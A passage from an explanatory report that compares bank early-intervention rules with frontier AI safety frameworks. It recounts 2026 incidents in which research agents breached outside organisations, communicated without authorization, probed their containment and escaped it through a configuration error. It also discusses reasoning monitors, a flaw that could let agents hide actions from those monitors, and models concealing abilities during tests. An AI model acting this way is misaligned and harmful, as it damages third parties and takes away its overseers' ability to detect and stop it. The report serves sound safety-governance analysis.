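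OpenAI had about six weeks to act on the early signs. The people who saw them in May did not report them in a way that reached the leaders handling the July 5 incident. Those leaders addressed the weaknesses they knew about and let the evaluations resume, without understanding that agents had been communicating or what the agents' internet access meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points out this gap. Faster sensors would not have closed it, because people had already seen the signs.

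There was also a gradual decline, hidden like those at the banks. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorized communication between agents had both become more frequent as training went on.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The new procedure aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. Responders then have another 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. With more than a day's warning, a response within an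 hour would easily satisfy the timing condition.

That estimate may be too favorable. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize this kind of behavior after studying the incident, and a monitor usually does better on a case its designers have already seen than on a new one. The procedure also relies on people to pause an expensive experiment while they're still unsure what is happening.

The incident exposed a problem with the ladder, because the evaluation meant to determine which protections a model needed was dangerous before anyone knew the result. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the full safeguards it uses for customers, which it believes would have prevented the attack. A bank's quarterly report carries no comparable risk, although publishing one can frighten depositors.

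The attack did not require Critical-level capability. The main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, also took part. The cyber levels measure what a model can do, but the harm in July also depended on what the agents tried to do and how well OpenAI contained them.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for an independent investigation. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers June 26 to July 13, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out the warnings in May and the last six days before the alert, which matter most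 for judging how quickly OpenAI responded.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations in evaluations dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. At least one breach therefore went undisclosed for about three months or more.

### What triggered the pauses

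After finding that its agents were connected to the attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the jobs to resume one at a time. On July 28, it announced that it had also deactivated and encrypted the research model (OpenAI, 2026). The longer pauses that followed had several causes.

| Developer and period | What stopped | Trigger |
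|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The July attack |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The July attack and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Possible Critical ability |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Another containment failure |
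| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Safeguards below the standard it wanted |

Only the August 7 pause clearly followed from a rung on OpenAI's ladder. By August 18, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to unexpected activity by agents on government websites. OpenAI had restarted its large training run under stricter requirements weeks earlier, but those requirements did not prevent the incident.

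The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on October 23. Before resuming training, it had cut the training environment off from the internet and sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed.

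This time, OpenAI's own monitoring detected the problem. The company has also introduced a central system, Control Room, which halts a model within 35 seconds after a person or the monitor triggers a stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that each model needs authorization from the system before it produces an answer. If Control Room fails, the models it covers also stop. Detection is therefore now the slow step, because there is almost no delay between the decision to stop a model and the stop.

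METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents. Its review of past activity was still finding incidents three months after the July attack, so some may have gone undetected for much longer than eight days.

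### From October to December

OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria, then released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. The next day it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which organizes its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This structure fits what happened in July better than a ladder that mainly restricts what customers can do.

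Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks because it wanted safer and better aligned models than its current methods could assure. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said the delay would last longer if security was not good enough by January.

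Stopping before pretraining gives a developer the most time, because the new abilities don't exist yet. However, Anthropic set the standard itself and can decide when it has met it. Smaller research projects also continued, which recovered some of the lost time and added to the company's knowledge of how to build more capable models.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that unreleased models surpassed every public one in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies. Anthropic said that this would not eliminate the risks. The July attack supports that view, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that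 did most of the damage.

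## Bank rules designed for fast failures

A regulator who expects banks to fail quickly can set earlier triggers, require protection that works without a warning, slow the outflow of money, or skip the middle rungs and prepare to close the bank. US authorities have tried or considered versions of all four, and the 2023 failures give a rough idea of what each would have changed.

### Triggers other than capital

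A noncapital trigger would move a bank onto a rung because of a problem that tends to appear before its capital falls, such as interest-rate risk, poor management or too many similar assets. The supervisor would then have to act, as under PCA. GAO recommended in 2011 that bank regulators consider such triggers. In 2024 it suggested the idea to Congress, which had not acted on it by February 2026.

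Rapid growth would have been easy to measure. From 2019 to 2021, assets grew by 198 percent at SVB and 134 percent at Signature, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. A trigger based on interest-rate risk could have fired at First Republic in the summer of 2022, when the bank exceeded its own limits, about eight months before it closed. SVB's managers ended a breach by changing the model's assumptions, so a trigger there would have required the supervisor to set those assumptions. Neither kind of trigger would have caught Heartland, which looked sound until its chief executive started wiring money out.

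Congress had already ordered a broader ladder for large bank holding companies in section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve's December 2011 proposal based its triggers on capital, liquidity, risk management and market prices. Portilla's *The March 2023 Banking Sector Turmoil* describes the proposal's four levels.

| Level | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| 1. Heightened review | Closer supervision at the first signs of distress |
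| 2. Initial remediation | Limits on dividends and acquisitions; assets may grow by no more than 5 percent in a quarter or a year |
| 3. Recovery | Capital restoration plan; no dividends, growth or discretionary bonuses; possible removal of managers |
| 4. Resolution | The Fed considers whether to recommend closing the firm |

In 2014 the Fed adopted other Dodd-Frank standards and said that early remediation would follow after more study. It never adopted the rule.

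Portilla, who wants the Fed to revive it, concedes that choosing triggers is hard, that rules written after a crisis tend to fit that crisis, and that a remedy can weaken a struggling bank further. He replies that the Fed shouldn't ignore a statute because the rule is hard to design. His reply answers the legal question but doesn't address how many healthy banks would set off the triggers.

Correia and colleagues' model flags about 32 surviving banks for every one that fails within the year, and their companion study found that stricter supervision saved the insurance fund about 9 percent of a failing bank's assets. Assuming all the banks are the same size, a measure that saves this much pays for itself only if it costs each wrongly flagged bank less than about 0.28 percent of its assets. A temporary limit on dividends might cost less than that, because the money stays in the bank, but a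 forced sale of assets probably wouldn't. This rough estimate leaves out the wider damage from a panic, which would justify spending more.

Regulators could also get an earlier warning by counting unrealized losses in the capital ratio. In 2013 they let most banks leave out such losses on available-for-sale bonds, after banks complained that counting them would make capital volatile. In March 2026 they proposed that certain large banks count gains and losses on some securities after a transition period, according to EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*. If the final rule covers only available-for-sale bonds, it will leave out held-to-maturity bonds, which accounted for most of SVB's losses.

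### Cash and collateral for a two-day run

Some protections work even if nobody foresees the run. The liquidity coverage ratio requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of net outflows under stress, as Cato Institute's *Easing Liquidity Rules Won’t Work If the Fed Keeps Paying Banks* explains. The assets are available from the first day, so the rule can help even when a run is short. How much it helps depends on how large an outflow the rule assumes and how fast the bank can turn the assets into cash.

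Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and holds $30 million of liquid assets because the rule assumes that $30 million will leave in a month. If customers ask for $85 million in two days, the share SVB expected to lose, the bank is $55 million short. It may run out even sooner, because a bank can't always sell securities as fast as depositors leave. *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026) reports that Travis Hill, the FDIC's chair, drew that lesson from SVB.

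Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller of the Currency, suggested in January 2024 that mid-sized and large banks should also have to cover five days of stressed outflows. Such a rule would assume faster withdrawals and give more weight to cash and to borrowing that a bank can arrange the same day.

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, had proposed a stricter rule in his 2016 book *The End of Alchemy*. Banks would place assets at the central bank in advance, and the central bank would decide how much it would lend against each. A bank's reserves plus the total it could borrow would have to cover all its deposits and short-term debt. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers, officials and academics, similarly recommended in January 2024 that banks be required to cover all runnable liabilities, including uninsured deposits.

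The balance sheet in Scott and Kortje's *Lender of Last Resort* shows roughly how SVB would have measured up at the end of 2022. The lending percentages below are illustrative assumptions, and the figures are in billions of dollars.

| Collateral | Value | Share the Fed would lend | Borrowing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-to-maturity bonds, at market value | 76.2 | 95% | 72.4 |
| Available-for-sale bonds | 26.1 | 95% | 24.8 |
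| Loans | 73.6 | 60% | 44.2 |
| Less existing secured borrowing | | | −13.0 |
| Total | | | 128.4 |

SVB had about $162 billion of uninsured deposits, so it would have been $34 billion short. Its remaining assets, including cash, came to only about $21 billion. The bank would have had to attract fewer uninsured deposits or replace some of them with long-term funding. The requirement would also have tightened as interest rates rose, because the central bank lends against a bond's current value, so it would have reflected the losses that SVB's capital ratio left out.

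SVB expected withdrawals of $142 billion over two days. If it had already pledged all its assets to the Fed and had $14 billion in cash, it could have borrowed enough to cover them. Scott and Kortje therefore question the Fed's conclusion that SVB lacked the collateral to meet the run. The example suggests that SVB would have only narrowly covered the withdrawals, and it would have fallen short if the Fed had lent a slightly lower percentage of the value of SVB's loans. Scott and Kortje also blame the Fed and the federal home loan bank, whose procedures were too slow for a run this fast.

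Borrowing would not have repaired SVB's income. First Republic borrowed enough to pay its depositors but still failed 52 days after its run began, because the loans cost more than the deposits they replaced. If SVB had had collateral in place to borrow against, the authorities would have had weeks rather than hours to sell it, but it probably wouldn't have stayed independent. At Heartland, ready credit made things worse because the chief executive used it to fund the wires.

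Banks object mainly to the cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in March 2026 that large banks hold 25 percent of their balance sheets in safe assets, up from about 10 percent before the 2008 crisis, and that this reduces lending. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026), he wants collateral placed in advance at the discount window to count toward the liquidity coverage ratio, up to a cap. Regulators might base each bank's cap on how much it has shown it can use the window. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also called the window underused.

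Bessent's proposal uses King's device for a different purpose. King and the Group of Thirty would make banks cover more of their deposits than they do now, while Bessent would let a bank meet the existing requirement with fewer liquid assets. His version could still make some banks safer by getting them to set up and test the kind of borrowing arrangements that SVB had neglected. But it might not produce much extra lending, because, as the Cato Institute points out, the Fed pays banks almost 4 percent on their reserves, so they would have little reason to hold less.

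US policy on where banks should borrow has also been inconsistent. *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reports that new Fed supervisory principles in January 2026 favored funding from the federal home loan banks over preparing to use the discount window. Scott and Kortje would give the home loan banks no role in emergency lending. *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) reported on October 14 that a change to the liquidity ratio was imminent.

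### Wider deposit insurance

Insurance goes further than collateral because it removes the reason to run. Only 6 percent of SVB's deposits were insured, but after the bank failed, the government protected the rest too. It used an emergency exception that must be approved by two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Fed's board, and the Treasury secretary after consulting the president. Depositors could not know beforehand that the exception would be approved, so the guarantee did not stop the run on SVB.

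The main argument against insuring all deposits comes from the savings and loan crisis, in which insured depositors left their money in insolvent associations, allowing them to stay open for years. Full insurance would turn many fast failures into slow ones, which helps only if supervisors use the extra time. Defenders of wider cover can answer that uninsured depositors impose little discipline on banks anyway. SVB's bond losses, for example, were in its published accounts for a year before most of its customers reacted.

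In May 2023 the FDIC favored a compromise that would set much higher deposit insurance limits for the accounts businesses use to pay staff and suppliers. These businesses have the most trouble spreading their money across several banks. The higher limits would have covered many of SVB's ordinary clients, though perhaps not its ten largest depositors.

### Slowing growth and withdrawals

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can stop a run by limiting withdrawals. If the bank in the earlier example announces that it will stop paying after the twentieth withdrawal, the 80 people who can wait know that their money is safe, so they have no reason to withdraw. But the bank has to know how many people need their money early, because if 30 do, ten of them won't get it in time.

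A daily withdrawal limit of 10 percent of each balance would have spread the withdrawals SVB expected in two days over about nine days. That would have been long enough to look for a buyer, but some start-ups would have missed payroll.

Depositors who expect a limit on withdrawals also have a reason to leave before it starts. Investors in certain US money market funds had the same incentive from 2016, when those funds could begin charging fees or suspending withdrawals if their liquid assets fell below 30 percent of total assets. During the market panic of March 2020, investors pulled money out faster from the funds closest to that threshold. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals on this ground.

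A stay stops a failed firm's trading partners from canceling their contracts because of the failure. When the FDIC takes over a bank, US law gives it until 5 p.m. on the next business day to transfer the bank's derivatives before trading partners can cancel them. The stay begins only after the bank closes, and it doesn't cover ordinary deposits, which were the problem in 2023.

Growth limits act years earlier, by limiting how much money can run. SVB's holding company had $71 billion of assets in 2019, and the bank had 17 open supervisory concerns at year-end. If those concerns had put the company on level two of the Fed's 2011 proposal, the 5 percent growth limit would have kept its assets to about $78 billion at the end of 2021, instead of more than $200 billion. Most of the deposits that ran in 2023 would have gone to other banks.

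But the trigger might easily have fired too late, because few of those concerns were about liquidity or risk management. If the Fed had waited for the liquidity findings of November 2021, the limit would have taken effect when the growth was almost over. SVB might also have escaped the rule after Congress relaxed the requirements for mid-sized banks in 2018.

### Closing banks early and planning for their failure

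Early closure skips the rungs on which a bank tries to recover. PCA already requires closure at 2 percent capital, but that is often too late to avoid a loss. Suppose closing a bank destroys 5 percent of the value of its assets. The receiver can then repay every creditor only if the bank's true capital was at least 5 percent when it closed. PCA counts a bank with a 5 percent leverage ratio as well capitalized, so regulators might have to seize a bank in the top category to avoid a loss.

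After-tax estimates that count bond losses show SVB falling below 5 percent in the second quarter of 2022. The report due on July 30 would have shown this more than seven months before the run. But SVB's owners would have argued, with some reason, that the bank could recover if rates fell, as many savings and loan associations did after 1982. Benston and Kaufman would have given such owners time to raise capital or sell, but this works only if depositors keep their money in the bank in the meantime.

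Planning for a bank's failure costs much less than closing it. Portilla notes that the FDIC began working on a strategy for SVB on the evening of March 9, 2023, hours before the bank closed. He suggests triggers that would require the agency to start planning earlier. It could have begun in September 2022, when bond losses exceeded the holding company's equity by about $2.9 billion, or at the end of that year, after average deposits that paid no interest had fallen about 30 percent in nine months. The FDIC could have used the time to identify obstacles to a sale and line up buyers. Portilla also thinks news of the planning would have frightened SVB's directors into acting.

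The Credit Suisse rescue supports the case for planning. The Swiss authorities were already preparing four options when the second run came, and they completed the rescue in a weekend. If a bank survives, planning for its failure wastes some staff time but doesn't restrict the bank's lending, so an agency can tolerate many false alarms. Planning gets harder when the agency needs to approach buyers, because any bidder who hears about the plan could leak it.

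### When news of an intervention starts a run

Each of the three largest failures of 2023 shows how a remedy or a reassurance can go wrong. The run on SVB began when the bank announced it was raising capital. First Republic's final downgrade cut off its remaining borrowing capacity. Credit Suisse lost more money the day after the Swiss authorities vouched for it than on any other day that week. All three banks were already weak, so these events don't prove that the announcements caused the failures. Still, a supervisor has to consider what depositors will infer from an order.

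Depositors infer more from a trigger that rarely fires. If a trigger flags a tenth of all banks, as in the earlier example, learning that a bank was flagged raises a depositor's estimate of its risk of failure within a year from 0.34 percent to about 3 percent. Suppose a later and more accurate trigger flags only 40 banks, of which 20 fail. Learning that a bank is on that list raises the estimate to 50 percent, and few uninsured depositors would stay. False alarms therefore give the banks in real trouble some protection from runs, because depositors can't tell which of the flagged banks those are. Mild measures that reach many banks early are less likely to start a run than harsh measures that reach a few banks late.

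The discount window has the same problem. Bessent argues that if banks borrow there only in desperate times, "going to the window signals that things are really bad." Hill acknowledged in June 2026 that nobody had solved the problem. If healthy banks borrowed more routinely, each loan would be less alarming. Similarly, the Treasury put capital into nine large banks at once in October 2008, partly so that accepting the money would not mark any one of them as weak.

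It also helps that US agencies keep their examination ratings confidential, but a listed bank can't hide a share sale or a canceled dividend for long. A supervisor can reduce the danger further by getting the bank's collateral in place before ordering anything the public will notice.

### US supervision since 2025

US policy has since moved away from compulsory early action. On August 27, 2026, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final rule that narrows the grounds for criticizing a bank. The rule takes effect on November 2 (Federal Register, 2026).

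The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main grounds for an enforcement order. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if it continues, to harm them or create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention, a lesser formal finding, if they could reasonably expect such harm under foreseeable conditions or if the bank has broken a banking law. They can still make informal suggestions about anything else. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

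The agencies cite the bank failures of 2023 as a reason for examiners and banks to focus on material financial risks instead of policies, procedures and paperwork. SVB's record partly supports this, since the Fed's draft agreement with the bank left out interest-rate risk.

Critics who commented on the proposal said supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late. They also warned that the standard would miss unlikely but very damaging events. A bank with a 10 percent chance of a ruinous run next year is in serious danger, but few people would call the run likely.

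The agencies declined to attach a percentage or a deadline to "likely", and said that the right time horizon depends partly on how bad the harm could be. They said examiners can issue findings earlier, and that this lower standard could have dealt with SVB's risks. They argued that throughout 2022 examiners could have foreseen a large rise in interest rates and criticized a bank that was vulnerable to one. The rule's preamble also cites poor emergency funding arrangements as a practice that could threaten the insurance fund.

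This reply is only partly convincing, because SVB had many findings against it and the Fed was slow to turn them into orders. The new rule makes that step harder at the banks it covers, because under it, failing to correct a finding is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. In August 2023, by contrast, the FDIC had told examiners to consider stronger action when a bank left a concern uncorrected. Its officials told GAO that they intended to make such action the expected response.

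Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former vice chair for supervision, had objected to the proposal in a November 2025 speech published by Mondo Visione. He argued that weak management usually shows up in unclear responsibilities and ignored warnings before it affects capital or liquidity, so ratings based on financial harm that has already occurred are backward-looking. The final rule's definition of financial harm covers every component of the examination rating except management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*.

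Barr had also voted against a change to the Fed's own ratings for large banks. The change, which he compared to grade inflation, became final that month. It lets more large banks count as "well managed" and drops the presumption that a bank with significant deficiencies will face enforcement. Losing the "well managed" status was the only automatic consequence SVB suffered in 2022. Supporters of the change expect less enforcement and more room for banks to grow, according to a summary of the 2025 changes on Mondaq.

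The agencies also have fewer people to notice problems. Tarullo cites a plan announced in October 2025 to cut the Fed's supervision staff by 30 percent. In September 2026 a new rule allowed nearly 200 more banks to go 18 months between on-site examinations instead of 12, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Banks that failed after 2007 lost an average of 0.45 points of capital a quarter, so a similar bank could lose another 0.9 points in the extra six months. Its quarterly reports would show some of that decline, but an examiner often has to find the rest.

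Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders prefer a light touch and cut its resources, but he doesn't think reversing the cuts would be enough. He suggests that artificial intelligence, which banks increasingly use to manage their own risks, may eventually be the best way to help examiners see what is happening inside banks.

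## AI safety frameworks designed for sudden capability gains

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a safety margin. Anthropic removed it thirteen months later, having found no reliable way to work out how large it should be. Any ladder that has to handle sudden capability gains faces the same problem, and later designs are mostly attempts to get around it.

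### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic (2023) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US rules for handling dangerous microbes. It placed its models at ASL-2 and promised to look for warning signs of ASL-3 abilities while training new ones, and to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the security around it. A model would count as ASL-3 if, for example, it could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophic attack, or if further work costing less than 1 percent of its training could make it able to do so. The 1 percent condition provided some safety margin for techniques that improve a model after its developer has tested it.

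Anthropic originally kept a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its current models and the dangerous level, and tested every three months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the buffer and required full tests once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or once six months of better fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large one should be.

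Two looser protections replaced the buffer. Staff would informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

The margin formula derived earlier shows what the change meant. Anthropic roughly estimated that frontier models had improved between 2018 and 2024 as if their training compute had grown 35 times a year. Computing power grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and techniques applied after training added about 3, which was an informal guess. At that pace, one month brings a gain of about 1.34 times. Because this kind of progress multiplies, the terms of the formula multiply too:

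safety margin = 35^((test interval + response time) ÷ 12) × largest plausible jump

Times are in months. A jump of ten is a sudden gain equal to what ten times more compute would normally bring. The one month assumed for finishing the tests was Anthropic's target in 2024. The other response times and the size of the jump are illustrative.

| Case | Test interval | Response time | Largest jump | Margin needed |
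|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, 2023 interval; training stops when the tests end | 3 months | 1 month | none | 3.3× |
| Steady rise, 2024 interval; training stops when the tests end | 6 months | 1 month | none | 8× |
| The same, but training continues for three months while staff build safeguards | 6 months | 4 months | none | 19× |
| Steady rise and a jump, 2023 interval | 3 months | 1 month | 10× | 33× |
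| Jump, with constant testing and an instant stop | 0 | 0 | 10× | 10× |

A sixfold buffer would have covered a steady rise under the 2023 schedule and left room for a jump of about 1.8 times. With six months between tests, the same buffer would have been too small even without a jump.

Tests tied to compute come sooner when progress speeds up, which tests on a fixed schedule do not. Suppose effective compute grew 1,000-fold a year, roughly the rate that Anthropic defined in 2024 as dramatic acceleration. A developer testing every three months would need a tenfold margin, while one testing at every fourfold increase would need about sevenfold. But Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from results on a weighted mix of datasets, so averaging could hide a jump in one skill.

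### What version 3 kept and dropped

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026. It still lists capability thresholds, including help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer ties testing to multiples of effective compute.

Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, however long the model has posed those risks. PCA has a similar weakness, since its deadlines start on the day a bank has notice of its category.

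For future levels, Anthropic has replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a general standard that a developer should make a strong argument that its systems are safe. This works better for unforeseen dangers, because no list would have covered them. But a developer that hasn't chosen its safeguards in advance will have less ready when capabilities jump. Anthropic also writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with milder requirements. These would serve as warning rungs, which its current ladder lacks.

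The biggest change is that Anthropic now commits to delaying its work only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause, and it voluntarily postponed pretraining on this basis in November 2026. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

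Opinions on the change differ. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow in practice. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, but a promise the company can withdraw under competitive pressure gives little protection against a sudden capability gain, when that pressure is likely to be strongest.

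### Whether large margins stop harmless work

A margin large enough for a jump restricts the developer much earlier than necessary if no jump comes. If progress stays steady at 35-fold a year, a model crosses a trigger set 33 times below the dangerous level almost a year before it becomes dangerous. Without the allowance for a jump, the trigger would fire only four months before that point, so the allowance takes away nearly eight months of unrestricted work. Anthropic accepted in 2024 that it might apply stronger safeguards for a substantial period to models not demonstrably close to a threshold.

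Anthropic replied in an earlier statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that a pause gives a developer a direct reason to solve the safety problem, because solving it allows training to resume. Meanwhile, researchers can use the strongest models from the previous level to help build the safeguards. This answer is good when more effort can produce the missing safeguards, but weaker when nobody knows how to build them or when competitors keep training during the pause. Anthropic later gave competitors' continued training as its reason for limiting its promise.

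A developer doesn't have to stop training when a model crosses a distant trigger. It could respond at 33 times below the dangerous level with more frequent tests and better security, and stop training only much closer to that level. The 2024 policy had a modest version of this. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's responsible scaling officer could limit the next round of training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Smaller steps make it more likely that someone tests the model soon after a jump in capability, though they don't prevent the jump.

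### Alert thresholds and the testing schedule

Google DeepMind's safety framework builds the margin into its early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, a score at which a model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and models gain at most 20 points between rounds. An alert threshold of 60 would then give at least one warning. But a model that jumped from 40 to 90 between rounds would be well past the danger level before it triggered an alert.

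Alert thresholds therefore suit progress that is fast but continuous, and skills that improve in moderate steps. They would have been useless for Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, whose success rate jumped from almost zero to nearly 100 percent. A lower threshold gives more warning but flags more harmless models. Each false alarm requires a round of closer testing, which is a much smaller burden than a pause.

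The testing schedule matters as much as the threshold. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic began with a simpler preliminary check and ran the full tests only if a model looked notably more capable than the last one fully tested. This saved work but depended on the preliminary check to detect a jump. The six-month limit guarded against a missed jump because it applied whether or not anyone had noticed a change. If a developer waits for signs of a jump before testing more often, it will be late to detect jumps that happen without warning.

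*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly, so thresholds need safety margins and developers should specify their safeguards in advance. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

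Several of the gaps are directly relevant to capability jumps. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, so a jump in a skill outside their standard categories could go untested. They also tended to promise safeguards later and often used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do in practice, and they finished before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also point out that an AI system might conceal its abilities during a test, and more frequent testing would not solve that problem.

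### Safeguards before the training run

If a developer can't be sure of detecting a jump in time, it can put the safeguards in place before training starts. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to have the security measures for containing an ASL-3 model ready before it trained one, and its measures against misuse ready before it released one. It also promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. The changelog in the current policy records that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped the promise to write each level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities don't come in neatly ordered levels.

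In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to have safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: that a model lacks dangerous abilities, that its safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

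Before a run begins, the first kind of argument is only a forecast, and a jump in capability would prove it wrong. The second kind is less vulnerable to a jump because it assumes the model has the ability and relies on the safeguards to contain it. But the developer still has to decide how capable a model to assume. If it expects a model at OpenAI's High level, it could build the training environment to the standard for Critical, one rung up. That would provide the right protection for a jump of one rung, but not for a jump of two.

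OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 while it brought its research systems up to the Critical standard. If it had applied the next level's security from the start, much of that delay would have come earlier, when it was less urgent, and the model would have been better protected in the days before anyone tested it.

This approach has no false alarms in the usual sense, because nothing has to trigger it, but the developer must prepare for every run. If preparation takes six weeks per run and one run in twenty produces a dangerous jump in capabilities, the developer spends 120 weeks preparing for each jump it contains. The actual time should be lower, since the developer can reuse a secure training environment for many runs.

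Developers have tried parts of this design, including Anthropic in its November delay and OpenAI before its October restart. The record is mixed because the stricter requirements OpenAI adopted in August did not prevent the September containment failure.

### Mehta's mix of slow and fast triggers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for the whole sector, whereas the designs described so far cover one developer at a time. It adapts Basel III, the international bank standards written after the 2008 crisis, to the models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would set each model's basic requirements using measures that change slowly, and a model that crossed a dangerous-capability threshold would immediately face tighter controls.

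The system has three main measures. The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, with A and R both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second measure counts the hours testers have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. The third, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

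Mehta works through an invented model that a large developer uses as a research agent. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Measure | Result | Threshold for the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk, best estimate | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Compute-at-risk, cautious estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | at least 1,000 required |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | at least 0.75 required |

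The coordinator uses the cautious estimate, which takes the highest plausible values for autonomy and reach. The developer in the example disclosed only part of the agent's access to tools, so the range of plausible values is wide and the model falls in the strictest tier. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those came from the developer's own team and are counted at only 30 percent.

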